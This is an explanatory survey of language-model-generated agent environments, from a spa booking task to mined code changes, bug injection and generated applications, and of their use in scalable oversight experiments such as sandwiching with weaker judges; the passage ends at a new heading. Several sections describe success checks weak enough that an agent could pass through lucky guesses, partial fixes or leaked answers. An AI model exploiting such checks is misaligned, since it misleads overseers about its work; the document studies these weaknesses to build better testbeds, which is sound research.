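# Automatically generated environments for AI agents and their use in testing oversight

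## What a generated agent environment is and why oversight researchers want one

An AI agent is a language model that does a job by calling software tools. It reads the result of each call and chooses the next one, until it stops and reports that the job is done. An agent environment is the software the agent works in. It consists of some state, such as a database or a folder of files, and tools that read or change that state. A task adds an instruction, a starting state and a success check, which is a procedure (usually a program) that determines whether the agent succeeded. An episode is one complete attempt at a task.

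People used to write agent environments by hand, mostly to compare models. Since 2025, companies and university groups have had language models write them in bulk, because reinforcement learning, the training method behind most current agents, uses up tasks far faster than people can write them. The technical report on *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes thousands of generated environments used to train the model. Researchers who study oversight, meaning how well a person or a model can judge an agent's work, are interested in these environments because they need a large stock of finished work whose quality they already know.

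### A massage for Sarah

In *General Agent* (2026), the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect released a corpus of 4,504 tasks across 1,040 domains. More than 1,000 agents running the model GLM-5.1 wrote the initial corpus in parallel over several days, with hardly any supervision. A small example is day_spa_t0, the simplest task in the day spa domain.

The spa's database has three kinds of record. A service has a name, a category, a duration and a price. A therapist has a list of service categories they can perform and an availability flag. An appointment links a customer's name to a service and a therapist. The database starts with ten entries in total, plus two fields that name the customer and the service the success check should look for.

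The agent gets three tools. Two list the services and the therapists. The third books an appointment if the therapist is free and performs that kind of treatment, then marks the therapist as unavailable. The instruction is a message from a customer called Sarah, who asks the agent to book a Swedish massage with any available therapist who does massage, without checking back with her.

The task comes with a reference solution, meant to be correct, that lists the services, lists the therapists, and books service S1 with therapist T1 under the name Sarah. The success check is a few lines of code that return 1 if any appointment has the right customer, the right service and the status "booked", and 0 otherwise.

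The pipeline runs this check twice before adding the task to the corpus. It must return 0 on the untouched database, since otherwise the task would already be solved, and 1 after the pipeline replays the reference solution. This catches obviously broken tasks, but it tests the check on only two final states, and an agent can reach many others. The code returns 1 at the first matching appointment, so it would pass an agent that also booked Sarah a second treatment she didn't request. It would also fail an agent that entered her name as "Sarah (new customer)", even though any receptionist would accept the booking.

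It therefore helps to distinguish the outcome label, which is the pass or fail that the success check assigns, from the ground truth, which is whether the episode really met the task's requirements. The two will seldom differ on a task this easy, which GPT-5-mini and GLM-5.1 each passed in all 50 of their attempts. The spa also has harder versions, with budgets, misspelled requests and far larger databases, where the check has more chances to be wrong.

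### The formal definition

The standard way to describe an agent's environment in reinforcement learning is as a partially observable Markov decision process. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for agents that consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a set of observations, a function that produces those observations, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

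In generated environments each element corresponds to a piece of software. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, a pipeline that produced 1,000 database-backed environments, let the database define the states, the tool layer define the actions, observations and transitions, and the verification code supply the reward. Applied to the spa, that gives:

| Element | Meaning | In day_spa_t0 |
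|---|---|---|
| State | Everything that holds in the world at one moment | The full contents of the database |
| Action | A move open to the agent | A tool call with its arguments |
| Transition | How an action changes the state | A booking adds an appointment and makes the therapist unavailable; listing changes nothing |
| Observation | What the agent receives back | The list or confirmation that the tool returns |
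| Reward | The score | 1 or 0 from the success check |

The process is "partially observable" because the agent never sees the state itself. Sarah's agent does not know which therapists exist until it calls the tool that lists them, and no tool shows it the two fields that the success check uses. It must choose each action based on the history, which consists of all earlier actions and everything the tools returned. The rule that turns a history into a choice of action is the agent's policy, and in a language model the policy is encoded in the model's parameters.

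The general definition allows a reward at every step, but most agent environments give a single reward between 0 and 1, computed from the final state s_T. The overview *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* writes this as r = R(s_T). If the reward is 0 or 1 and nothing is discounted, the agent's expected reward on a task equals its pass rate, the share of repeated attempts that succeed. This limits oversight research because a check that reads only the final state cannot detect what the agent did on the way there unless the database keeps a trace of it.

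Some environments also need a simulated user, because real customers interrupt, while Sarah speaks only once. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by five components: the task with its requirements, the starting workspace, the tools and permissions, the policy of a simulated user, and the verifier. The simulated user can read a first draft and then replace the source table, so that the agent has to redo the analysis. The verifier combines program checks with a language model's assessment, so the outcome label depends partly on a model's judgment.

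### Pass or fail as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, the success check grades each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the choices in the better attempts more probable. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four passes, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passing attempt scores about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all four pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The task of booking Sarah's massage is therefore useless for training a model that always books it correctly. Prime Intellect accordingly left the seed tasks out of its own training run,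 in which the average reward rose from 30% to about 70% over 200 steps.

Hand-built test suites contain a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, according to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, which is enough to evaluate a model but far too few to train one. They contain even fewer distinct environments. Wang and colleagues count three in τ²-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents, and five in TheMCPCompany, which tests agents on business software. A model trained on only three environments can learn the quirks of those three. Live services are a poor substitute, since many have no public programming interface and training requires thousands of stable interactions with each one. Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of their environments at every training step, and no airline would let researchers use its booking system on that scale.

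### Written by hand, written by a model, or made up on the spot

People use the word "generated" for three different things. In procedural generation, a person writes a program that turns random seeds and parameters into tasks. For example, the program might draw a random list of numbers, set the task of sorting it in ascending order, and compute the answer itself. *RLVE* (2025) offers 400 hand-engineered environments for reasoning problems. Each can produce as many instances as needed, and the answers are as reliable as the program, but a programmer has to spend time on every new kind of problem.

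The day spa is a model-generated environment. A language model wrote its code, data, instruction and success check, but an ordinary computer runs it without further input from that model. The same tool call on the same database returns the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong.

A language model can also simulate the environment live, making up a plausible reply to each of the agent's tool calls. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this approach, in which the state changes within the model's own computation, from model-written code, in which the state changes when a computer runs the program. Live simulation needs no code and can imitate services that would be very hard to rebuild. Simia, one system the paper reviews, used a single model as user, agent and environment at once and produced over 90,000 artificial transitions from a handful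 of examples.

Even rare errors in the replies can make long episodes unreliable. The same survey cites a study in which models predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in structured text worlds. At that rate, if errors are independent, only about 60% of 50-step episodes would be free of them. Wang and colleagues also object to the cost, since each step may take another model call.

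For oversight research, the bigger problem is the missing record. If a model simulating the spa confirms a booking and forgets it six turns later, researchers have no database to check whether Sarah has an appointment. An environment written in code keeps that record. In practice, pipelines mix the methods. The simulated users in *Cowork-Gym* improvise, but the files they argue over are real.

### Judging work one cannot check

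*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, even after they reach and pass human-level performance. Agents are hard to supervise even before that point because they produce so much to review. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes runs that are hundreds of steps long and too numerous for people to read in full.

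Experimenters testing an oversight method cannot tell whether the overseer judged the work well if they cannot judge it themselves. Bowman and colleagues adopted a way around this called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less able group, which is in the position that everyone may occupy with later systems, tries to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. The experts come in only at the end to assess the result.

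Because experts are expensive, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design and used multiple-choice questions with a known answer key. Participants who could question an unreliable chat model outscored that model by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. However, this design doesn't show how well an expert overseer would have done. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) later extended sandwiching beyond exam questions by having people without programming expertise direct a strong coding model, with expert evaluation again as the standard.

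When researchers test oversight of agents, a success check can serve as the answer key. The agent attempts a task, an overseer judges the record of the episode without seeing the outcome label, and the experimenter compares the verdict with the label. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the general problem in terms of R, the signal that a fallible overseer gives, and R*, the true signal, which is normally unavailable. It calls for testbeds that start from a known R*. Generated environments come close to this, but the outcome label is only as accurate as the code that produces it.

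The overseer also has to be weaker than the agent in some respect. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) list the options that earlier experiments used, such as using a smaller model as judge or giving the judge less information, and add one of their own, which was to give a calculator to the agent but not to the judge. They also show that raw accuracy is misleading, because a judge who believes everything without checking scores over 90% if the agent is right over 90% of the time. They instead compare how far the judge believes an agent arguing for the true answer with how far the judge believes one arguing for the false answer, which requires the experimenter to know which answer is true.

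Both oversight experiments with known answers were small. Bowman's used 100 questions for each task, and Pallavi Sudhir's used 100. At that size, the measured accuracy of an overseer who is right 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Distinguishing an 80% method from an 85% one takes roughly 900 episodes per method, with the usual statistical thresholds and separate episodes for each. Measuring how often the overseer catches failures takes more, because only failed episodes count. An agent that passes nine times in ten must run about 9,000 episodes to supply 900 failures. The experimenter needs many different tasks for these episodes, because an overseer who understands Sarah's request once will understand it every time it is repeated.

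Running the agents still costs money. The roughly 26,000 episodes released with *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which cover five benchmarks of long tasks, cost over $100,000, or about four dollars each. A more basic limit, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge, is that an oversight method that does well in such experiments may do so only in domains where the truth is available.

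The number of tasks, at least, is no longer the constraint. *SWE-Universe* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, turned proposed code changes on GitHub into 807,693 software-engineering environments, and Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* put about 365,000 existing tasks behind one interface. In October 2026 Zou and colleagues reported 64,900 generated environments for office and other professional work. These are counts of tasks more than of worlds. Each of the 64,900 environments has only one task, whereas the five spa tasks all came from one small database.

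## Tasks from seeded programs and existing code

A language model wrote both the day spa's success check and the reference solution used to test it, so both could contain the same misunderstanding. Tasks depend less on a model's judgment when a hand-written program generates the problem and computes its answer, or when a pipeline starts from code that programmers have already written, repaired and tested.

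### Problems computed from a seed

In a procedural, or seeded, generator, the seed fixes every random choice, so the same seed always gives the same problem. For example, the program might first use the seed to pick the answer, x = 4 and y = −1. It then picks coefficients, prints the equations 2x + 3y = 5 and x − y = 5, and asks for x and y.

Many problems can't be built backwards from the answer like this, so the generator needs a separate program to solve them. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) connects 28 families of problems to established solvers, including theorem provers for logic, a planning engine and an algebra package. Each generator has a single difficulty setting, which controls whatever makes that kind of problem hard, such as the length of a plan or the depth of a proof. If that quantity has to be a whole number, the program rounds at random, so a setting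 that corresponds to 3.4 variables gives three variables in 60% of problems and four in the rest. GPT-5 did worse at level 5 than at level 0 on most families, so the setting works roughly as intended, but the levels aren't matched across families, and level 3 in logic may not be as hard as level 3 in algebra. Generating ten million examples took about three days on 48 processor threads.

The 400 environments in *RLVE* also adjust their difficulty during training. As the model gets better at one kind of problem, the generator produces harder instances of it.

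Some generators produce a candidate task and then check whether it is usable. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) does this for defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands only until a stronger argument defeats it (for example, the shop is open on Mondays, unless this Monday is a public holiday). It defines an instance as x = G(τ, ℓ, p, c, s), where τ is one of 12 kinds of task, ℓ is one of 15 settings for the structure of the problem, p and c each select one of two rules for ranking competing arguments, and s is the seed. The generator G builds a candidate set of rules and claims and tests whether it contains the kind of reasoning the task is about. A symbolic argumentation engine then computes which claims stand. G discards candidates that fail either step. The fixed benchmark has 1,440 accepted instances, two for each of the 720 combinations of τ, ℓ, p and c.

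In six of the twelve tasks, the model has to change the rules to make a claim hold or fail. Many different changes would work, so the engine applies the submitted change and recomputes the outcome instead of comparing the submission with a stored answer. Deveci and colleagues also ran a second, independently written engine over 11,400 evaluations, and it reproduced every stored result. This comparison would miss only errors that occur in both engines.

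All three suites consist of single-answer puzzles, even though RLVE calls its generators environments. The model reads a problem and returns an answer without changing any state, so an overseer could judge its reasoning but would have no actions to judge.

CodeGym turns programming exercises with known solutions into agent environments. Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, had a language model break each solution into small tools. In one exercise, the task is to find the number closest to K in a sorted list, which a programmer would ordinarily do with a short function. In the CodeGym version, the agent can't see the list and has only three tools. One returns the list's length and K, another returns the number at a chosen position, and the last submits the answer.

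In their example, the hidden list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and K is 8. The agent looks up position 2 (counting from 0) and finds 9, then position 0 and finds 2, then position 1 and finds 5. Since the list is sorted, no later number can be closer to 8 than 9 is, and the agent submits 9. The lookup at position 0 was unnecessary, but the one at position 1 was needed because an 8 could have been there. An agent that skipped it and submitted 9 anyway would have received the same reward for a lucky guess.

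In this pipeline, the model writes the tools and the test inputs, and the known solution computes the right output for each input. To check that the tools were adequate, Du and colleagues had a model write ten programs to solve the exercise using only those tools, and accepted the environment if at least one program passed every test. They then removed tasks that needed fewer than 10 or more than 256 tool calls, or that a mid-sized model solved too often. This left over 80,000 task configurations in about 13,000 environments, with an average of 44 steps to a solution. Models that reason at length sometimes worked out the answer without the tools once they had all the information, so Du and colleagues made harder versions for them.

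### Mining merged code changes

GitHub, which hosts most open-source software, holds a large stock of solved programming problems. Someone reports a fault in an "issue", and someone else proposes a code change, called a pull request, that often includes new tests. The project's maintainers then merge it. A pipeline can restore the code to its state just before the change and give the agent the issue as its instruction. The tests check whether the agent succeeded, and the programmer's change serves as the reference solution.

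The difficult part is making old code run, since each version needs its own mix of libraries. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 Python tasks from about 12,800 repositories (each holding one project's code and history). They considered only projects with at least five stars from GitHub users, and only changes that had a written issue and touched code other than tests. One agent read the project's documentation. A second wrote the instructions for building a Docker image, which is a packaged copy of an operating system with all the software the project needs. A third wrote the evaluation script. The pipeline ran the script twice, and it had to fail with only the tests added and pass with the programmer's full fix. A fourth agent read the logs to catch scripts that reported success without running any tests.

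This took two weeks on 64 machines, which processed about 572,000 pull requests. About 8% of those became OpenSWE tasks.

The answers in these mined tasks are not entirely human-made, because the third agent chose which tests to run and wrote extra ones when it judged the originals incomplete. Even an unmodified pull request can be a poor match for its issue. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the issue requires a check on the full hash of a commit, the long code that identifies a version of the software, but the test checks only the first seven characters. In another, the issue names the file and the string to change, so little is left to solve.

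Construction cost $891,000, or about $20 per task. Fu and colleagues then spent roughly $576,000 on sampling episodes and selecting among them. The model GLM-4.7 attempted every task four times, and they kept successful episodes only from tasks that it solved once or twice. This left about 13,000 episodes from roughly 9,000 environments, so sampling and selection cost about $44 per episode kept. Researchers testing oversight would discard far fewer episodes, because failed ones are just as useful for that purpose.

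Other mined collections differ mainly in breadth. SWE-rebench V2 has about 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages and keeps adding recent pull requests, which models are less likely to have seen in training. Fu and colleagues report that Scale-SWE contains 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories, though only about a fifth of the tasks have been released.

### From a healthy repository to a hidden failing test

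Bug injection reverses this order. The pipeline first sets up one working version of a project, then breaks it hundreds of times. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used this method to produce 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories. The invented example below follows the same steps.

A calendar library, for example, might have a function that lists every date from a start date to an end date, using a loop that continues while `day <= end`. An agent installs the library and runs its existing tests. A person checks the installation instructions, which takes about seven minutes, and the library qualifies if more than 80% of its tests pass. The pipeline then saves a Docker image.

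Next, a language model receives the function and an instruction to introduce a subtle logical bug, along with three suggestions drawn at random from a list. One suggestion is to replace `<=` with `<`, and the model does so. The last day now goes missing from every list. (The instruction also forbids comments that point out the bug, because models tended to label their own sabotage.)

The pipeline runs the library's tests on the broken code. One test requests the dates from 1 to 3 March and checks for all three, but the code now returns only two, so the test fails. This test becomes the core of the success check, and the tests that still pass are used to detect new damage. If every test had still passed, the pipeline would have discarded the bug. Another model call then turns the code change, the source of a failing test and the test output into a bug report that includes a few lines of code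 to reproduce the problem.

In the original release, the failing test stayed in the repository, where the agent could read and run it. The tasks that Prime Intellect later adapted already left the failing test out of the code the agent works on. Prime Intellect's scoring program restores the test from the previous version of the code only after the agent has finished. The reference solution undoes the injected change.

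The experimenter knows which character is wrong, so they can check whether an overseer found the fault as well as whether its verdict was right. But the success check is only as thorough as the library's tests. If no test covers a date range that crosses the end of a month, an agent could repair the function only for ranges within one month and still pass.

Asking a model for a bug was one of several methods that Yang and colleagues used:

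| Method | How it produces a bug | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify | A model adds a bug to a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ |
| Rewrite | A model reimplements a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ |
| Procedural | A program makes a random edit, such as deleting a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | 0 |
| Undo a pull request | A model reverses a real change | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ |
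| Combine | A program merges bugs that already broke tests | 96.9% | 10,092 | 0 |

The instructions for the rewriting method don't mention bugs. The model tries to write the function correctly, and the tests catch its mistakes. Procedural edits create the fault without a language model, so they fit equally well with the seeded generators and the repository tasks.

The SWE-smith dataset cost $1,360, or less than three cents per task, plus about 20 hours of one person's time. That sum included bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks, but writing the remaining reports would cost about two and a half cents each. Each OpenSWE task cost over 700 times as much to build, but the tasks cover far more software, with three or four per repository compared with an average of 381 in SWE-smith. The data-analysis library pandas alone accounts for 2,277 SWE-smith tasks.

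Injected bugs may also differ from the ones programmers make. One remedy is to undo real pull requests. Yang and colleagues tried this on 100 existing tasks from the web framework Django and recreated 92 of them. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) instead trained a small model to produce bugs, using 13,407 real fixes from 688 repositories. Many random bugs also fall in code that no test covers. The pipeline in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has its model analyze the tests first and then break the behavior they check, which yielded about 140,000 candidate bugs from 77 repositories.

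### Terminal tasks

A terminal is a window for typing commands to a computer. An agent that can use one can convert files, configure servers or train a small model, as well as repair code. The usual format for terminal tasks comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 handmade tasks, each with an instruction, a Docker environment, tests and a reference solution. Pipelines that generate tasks in this format don't start from a merged pull request, so a language model writes more of each task.

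Of the methods here, Terminal-Lego, from *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), stays closest to an existing answer. It starts with questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow for which the asker accepted an answer. A model turns each question into an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and tests, writing each one using the earlier pieces. A second model reviews the tests for common defects, such as hardcoded values that don't match the task. The pipeline then builds the Docker image, runs the reference solution and keeps the task if the tests give a positive reward. Although the accepted answer helped a real person, a model wrote both the reference solution and the tests used to check it.

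*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) drew each task's specification from nine lists instead of starting from an existing problem. The lists cover things like the subject, the required skills, the user's persona and the number of commands needed. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a task to match each specification. Some tasks include an image, an audio file or a compiled program that the agent must inspect with command-line tools. A second model audited the results and judged 76.4% of the success checks too weak to enforce a correct solution. It also found that 10.9% of the tasks leaked the answer in the starting files. The same model then repaired what it could, leaving 13,565 tasks.

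Ivison and colleagues accepted tasks without first having a strong model solve them, which is the usual check. For roughly 40% of the tasks, every attempt during training failed, and the failures alone aren't enough to tell whether a task was hard or impossible.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminal-Task-Gen, the largest of these projects and the least strict about checking answers. Pi and colleagues converted 226,313 existing mathematics, coding and software problems by pasting them into a terminal agent's prompt. These have no tests, so they don't count as tasks in the sense used here, which requires a success check. A model wrote another 264,207 tasks with tests, some from existing problems in fields such as biology and physics, and others by combining three to five skills from a list. Pi and colleagues did not generate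 reference solutions for these, which they considered too difficult to get right without people to verify them. When DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted the tasks, 83,448 attempts passed, just under a third. Nobody knows how many of the others failed because of the agent and how many because of the test.

This mattered less for their purpose, which was to train smaller models to imitate the recorded episodes. Imitating all the episodes even worked better than imitating only the successful ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports using the same method to prepare 490,000 training samples. An oversight experiment would need more accurate labels, because wherever a label was wrong, an overseer who had judged correctly would be marked wrong.

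More recent pipelines devote more steps to the check. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a separate agent writes the tests inside the finished environment, where it can run and revise them. The pipeline in *FACET* (2026) runs each check twice, as the day spa's pipeline did, and makes up to five rounds of repairs to tasks that fail.

### What the 365,000 tasks are

Prime Intellect's July 2026 collection combines many of these sources:

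| Domain | Datasets | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 11 | about 198,000 | 54% |
| Terminal use | 4 | about 28,600 | 8% |
| Web search | 8 | about 137,600 | 38% |

SWE-smith, since extended to eight programming languages, is the largest source, with 83,519 tasks. OpenSWE supplies 36,884, SWE-rebench V2 supplies 32,079, and Scale-SWE supplies the 17,202 that remained after Prime Intellect removed tasks that failed validation. Almost all the terminal tasks come from TMax, listed at 14,600 tasks, and Terminal-Lego, at about 13,800. A small part of the collection comes from well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks people checked by hand.

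Most of the search tasks consist of a question and a way of scoring the answer, and whoever runs them has to supply a search tool. The agent then searches the live web, which changes from week to week. Only BrowseComp-Plus, with 830 questions, comes with a fixed library of about 100,000 documents and its own search tool. For at least 90,000 of the search questions, a language model judges whether the agent's answer is acceptable. The largest exception is WideSeek, which has 44,632 questions, some of which require a full table as the answer and are scored cell by cell. An oversight researcher who wants a saved environment and scoring by a program can therefore count on closer to 227,000 tasks than 365,000.

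### What stands behind the answer

Seeded generators offer the strongest guarantee because the answer follows from the formal problem. Lacombe and colleagues warn that a problem's wording may still not match its formal version, and that bugs in the generator may survive their checks. The range of subjects is also narrow, since every problem must have a formal statement that a program can solve. CodeGym adds actions and hidden information, but its worlds are still about lists, numbers and strings.

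In a mined task, people have already solved the problem and the project's maintainers have accepted the solution, so the task is possible if the environment works. However, the tests may reject an equally good solution because they depend on details such as the exact wording of an error message. A task made by injecting a bug is also solvable, since undoing the change restores the working code. Both methods need software that already has good tests, which in practice has mostly meant popular open-source Python projects.

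Terminal pipelines cover a wider range of subjects, but they rely on a model to write more of each task. When Ivison and colleagues sorted tasks into nine subject areas, 95% of SWE-smith fell under software engineering, while their own tasks were spread almost evenly. They could choose that balance because they didn't start from existing answers, but this also allowed the weak success checks.

Even the broadest of these collections covers only work with code and files. Merged pull requests don't provide tasks such as booking a massage, and a theorem prover can't check whether a customer got the appointment she wanted. Developers who want tasks about customers, calendars and refunds therefore have a model write the whole application.

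## Applications and databases written by language models

Agent World Model (AWM), a pipeline built by Wang and colleagues, starts with what users want to do in an application and then designs the database to support it, as software developers usually do. Apart from the prompts, the only human input was a list of 100 popular website names. GPT-5 wrote everything else: 1,000 applications with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks.

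### From a website's name to a working application

The model first expands the 100 names into descriptions of 1,000 websites, apps and business tools. Some are simplified copies of real services, such as Spotify and Gmail, and others are invented, such as PawSitter Network & Booking Hub. A language-model classifier then keeps those whose users mainly create, read, update and delete records. This excludes news sites and search engines, because a model can't convincingly fake their content. The pipeline also removes near-duplicates and limits the number of entries in common categories such as online shops.

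For each scenario, the model writes ten tasks, each a single sentence with all the details the agent will need. One task for a music service is to create a playlist with a given name and description, then add Daft Punk's ten most popular tracks. The tasks assume that the user has already logged in, and an agent must be able to complete them through tool calls alone.

These ten tasks serve as the specification for the database. The playlist task, for example, implies tables for artists, tracks and playlists, with a popularity score for each track. The model writes the commands that create the tables in SQLite, a database system that stores everything in one file. It includes only tables that the tasks need, and applications have 18.5 tables on average.

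Most tasks would be impossible with empty tables, so the model goes through the tasks again, works out what data they require, and writes it. For example, the database needs at least ten Daft Punk tracks. For search tasks, the instructions also call for records that don't match, for the agent to filter out. The average database starts with 129 records, compared with ten in the simplest version of the day spa.

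The model writes the tools in two steps. It first drafts a specification with each tool's name, purpose, inputs and outputs, then writes the whole application as one Python file, which averages nearly 2,000 lines. The specification comes first because in early trials the model often produced inconsistent code when it wrote 30 or more tools directly. Agents use the tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The pipeline starts the program and checks that it responds and can list its tools. Wang and colleagues told the model to leave out error handling, which may help explain why 44% of the bugs they later found by hand involved unusual inputs.

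The last step is the success check. Given the task and the starting database, the model writes a Python function that compares the database before and after an episode and returns evidence, such as which records changed. It also describes in words what success and failure would look like. After an episode, GPT-5 reads this evidence and the record of the agent's actions, then chooses one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error. A completed task earns a reward of 1, a partially completed one earns 0.1, and the others earn nothing. Wang and colleagues preferred this method after comparing it with code alone, but they also provide a code-only version.

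When generated code fails to run, another model call summarizes the error, and the model tries again with the summary added to its instructions. It can do this up to five times. The loop tolerates some errors, since it accepts a database if fewer than 10% of the tables or record insertions fail. If no attempt meets the threshold, the pipeline takes the best one and moves on. Few applications needed many attempts:

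| Stage | Success rate | Average attempts | Cost per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | – | – | $0.43 |
| Tasks | – | – | $0.56 |
| Database schema | 88.3% | 1.12 | $3.59 |
| Sample data | 88.2% | 1.12 | $13.75 |
| Tool specification | – | – | $23.74 |
| Application code | 86.8% | 1.13 | $12.81 |
| Success check | – | – | $2.21 |
| Total | | | $57.09 |

Wang and colleagues don't define a "sample". If it means one application in every row, an application with ten tasks costs 57 cents, about 4% of which goes on success checks. If a sample in the success-check row is a single task, the application costs about 77 cents.

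The loop catches code that crashes but not code that runs and does the wrong thing. Unlike the day spa's pipeline, AWM doesn't replay a reference solution, so some of its tasks may be blocked (made impossible by a defect in the environment).

### Writing the tasks last

AWM writes its tasks first and then creates data to fit them. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) creates the data before writing its tasks, because an agent can't, for example, cancel an order that isn't in the database. To build the applications, a model inferred what kind of application each task in two existing collections of tool-use tasks belonged to. It then planned each application's state, rules and tools, and wrote them as a Python class, a unit of code that holds data together with the functions that act on it.

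Before writing any tasks, EnvScaler runs each application through a test that AWM lacks. In each round, a testing agent that can see the current state but not the code calls a tool. Some calls should fail, such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. A checking agent then reads the tool's code, its reply and the resulting change in state, and judges whether the tool worked correctly. The pipeline runs 100 rounds and discards the application if the checking agent approves fewer than 85% of them. After this step, 191 applications remained, with an average of 18.6 tools each.

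An application can therefore pass even if the checking agent objected to 15 of the 100 calls. The checking agent may also be wrong, especially since Song and colleagues tested the code with smaller models than they used to write it. This is itself a small oversight problem, because a weaker model is judging a stronger one's work.

For each application that passes, a model generates several sets of starting data and writes a difficult task for each set, about 7,000 tasks in total. It breaks each task into a checklist and, for each item, writes a function that inspects the final state and returns true or false. The reward is the share of functions that return true, so an agent that completes three of four items gets 0.75.

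*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, generates the solution to a task before writing the task itself. Given the documentation for a set of tools, a model works out which fields a database would need to support them and writes the tools in Python. The pipeline then links any two tools where the output of one could be an input to the other, and follows these links at random to produce sequences of calls. A model merges sequences, removes redundant calls (such as looking up the same customer by name and then by email), and inserts reasoning steps, such as adding up prices that an earlier call returned. Finally, it fills in the database and writes a request that the sequence would satisfy.

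Running the sequence on the starting database produces a reference final state. An agent can take a different route, but it passes only if it ends in exactly the same state. The reference run guarantees that the required state can be reached with the tools, although the request may still describe that state badly. Exact comparison doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it can be too strict. If a tool stored a free-text reason for cancelling an order, an agent that phrased the reason differently would fail. Cai and colleagues produced 1,078 tasks this way, in only ten environments.

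The data in all these applications is fictional. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, describes a pipeline that collects data from the web instead. The pipeline takes about 2,000 themes from the specifications of real tool servers, tool documentation and product requirement documents. For each theme, an agent with a search engine, a browser and programming tools finds relevant data and saves it as structured files, then repeatedly searches for more. A coding agent writes tools to use the data, along with tests for each tool. The pipeline keeps each tool that compiles and passes more than half of its tests, which is a lenient standard because the same agent wrote the tools and the tests. The filtered collection has 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools.

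Some of the tasks come from random sequences of tool calls, as in AutoForge. For others, a model writes a question and then a Python program that answers it. The program can use loops and conditions, which a simple sequence can't express. Its output becomes the reference answer, and another generated program checks the agent's result against it. The pipeline keeps a task only if an agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts.

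Real data makes the content more believable, but a model still has to guess how the software behaves. For example, a hotel list from the web may be accurate even if the booking tool doesn't work like any real one.

### Tasks on request, and games

A user can also request tasks in plain language, such as ten email tasks of medium difficulty. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns such requests into tasks for OpenClaw and similar agents, which work with a person's email, files and online services. A model splits the request into actions the agent must take, constraints it must respect and objects that must exist. A second step writes the task, the starting data and the scoring rules. A validator then checks that the result includes each action, constraint and object, that the rules don't contradict each other, and that the task looks solvable. The solvability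 check is a single model call, and the pipeline doesn't run a solution.

The pipeline rarely writes a new application, because it draws on a library of mock services. If a request needs a service that the library lacks, a model builds one and asks the user to confirm the design. Reusing services keeps costs low. The 1,040 tasks cost $80, or about eight cents each. Li and colleagues count each task as an environment, but all 1,040 use combinations of the same 15 services.

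The mock services log every call, so an agent gets no credit for an action it only claims to have taken. Any forbidden action reduces the score to zero. Otherwise, 80% of the score is for completing the task and 20% is for how well the agent recovers from errors, which the services return at random on a quarter of calls. A language model can grade up to 55% of the completion part, or 44% of the total. The score is between 0 and 1, so an experimenter who needs a pass or a fail has to choose a cutoff.

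In *AUTOENV*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) generated small text-based games. Coding agents turn a theme into a program with three layers, which set the rules, what the player can see, and how the game describes what is visible. A game can therefore keep the same rules while hiding more or less of its state or describing it in misleading words. In eight of the games, names mean the opposite of what they suggest; for example, poison might restore health. An overseer who relied on common sense would misjudge good play in these games, so they could test whether an overseer has understood the rules.

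Zhang and colleagues started with 100 themes. They removed games that crashed or couldn't produce valid levels. They also had two models play each game and rejected it if the weaker model consistently scored higher, because this suggested that the reward had little to do with skill. From the remaining 65 games, they selected 36 with a good mix of rules and difficulty, with 358 levels in total. Each game cost $4.12 on average, several times the cost of an AWM application, even though the games have only about 470 lines of code and six possible actions.

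### Websites and desktop programs

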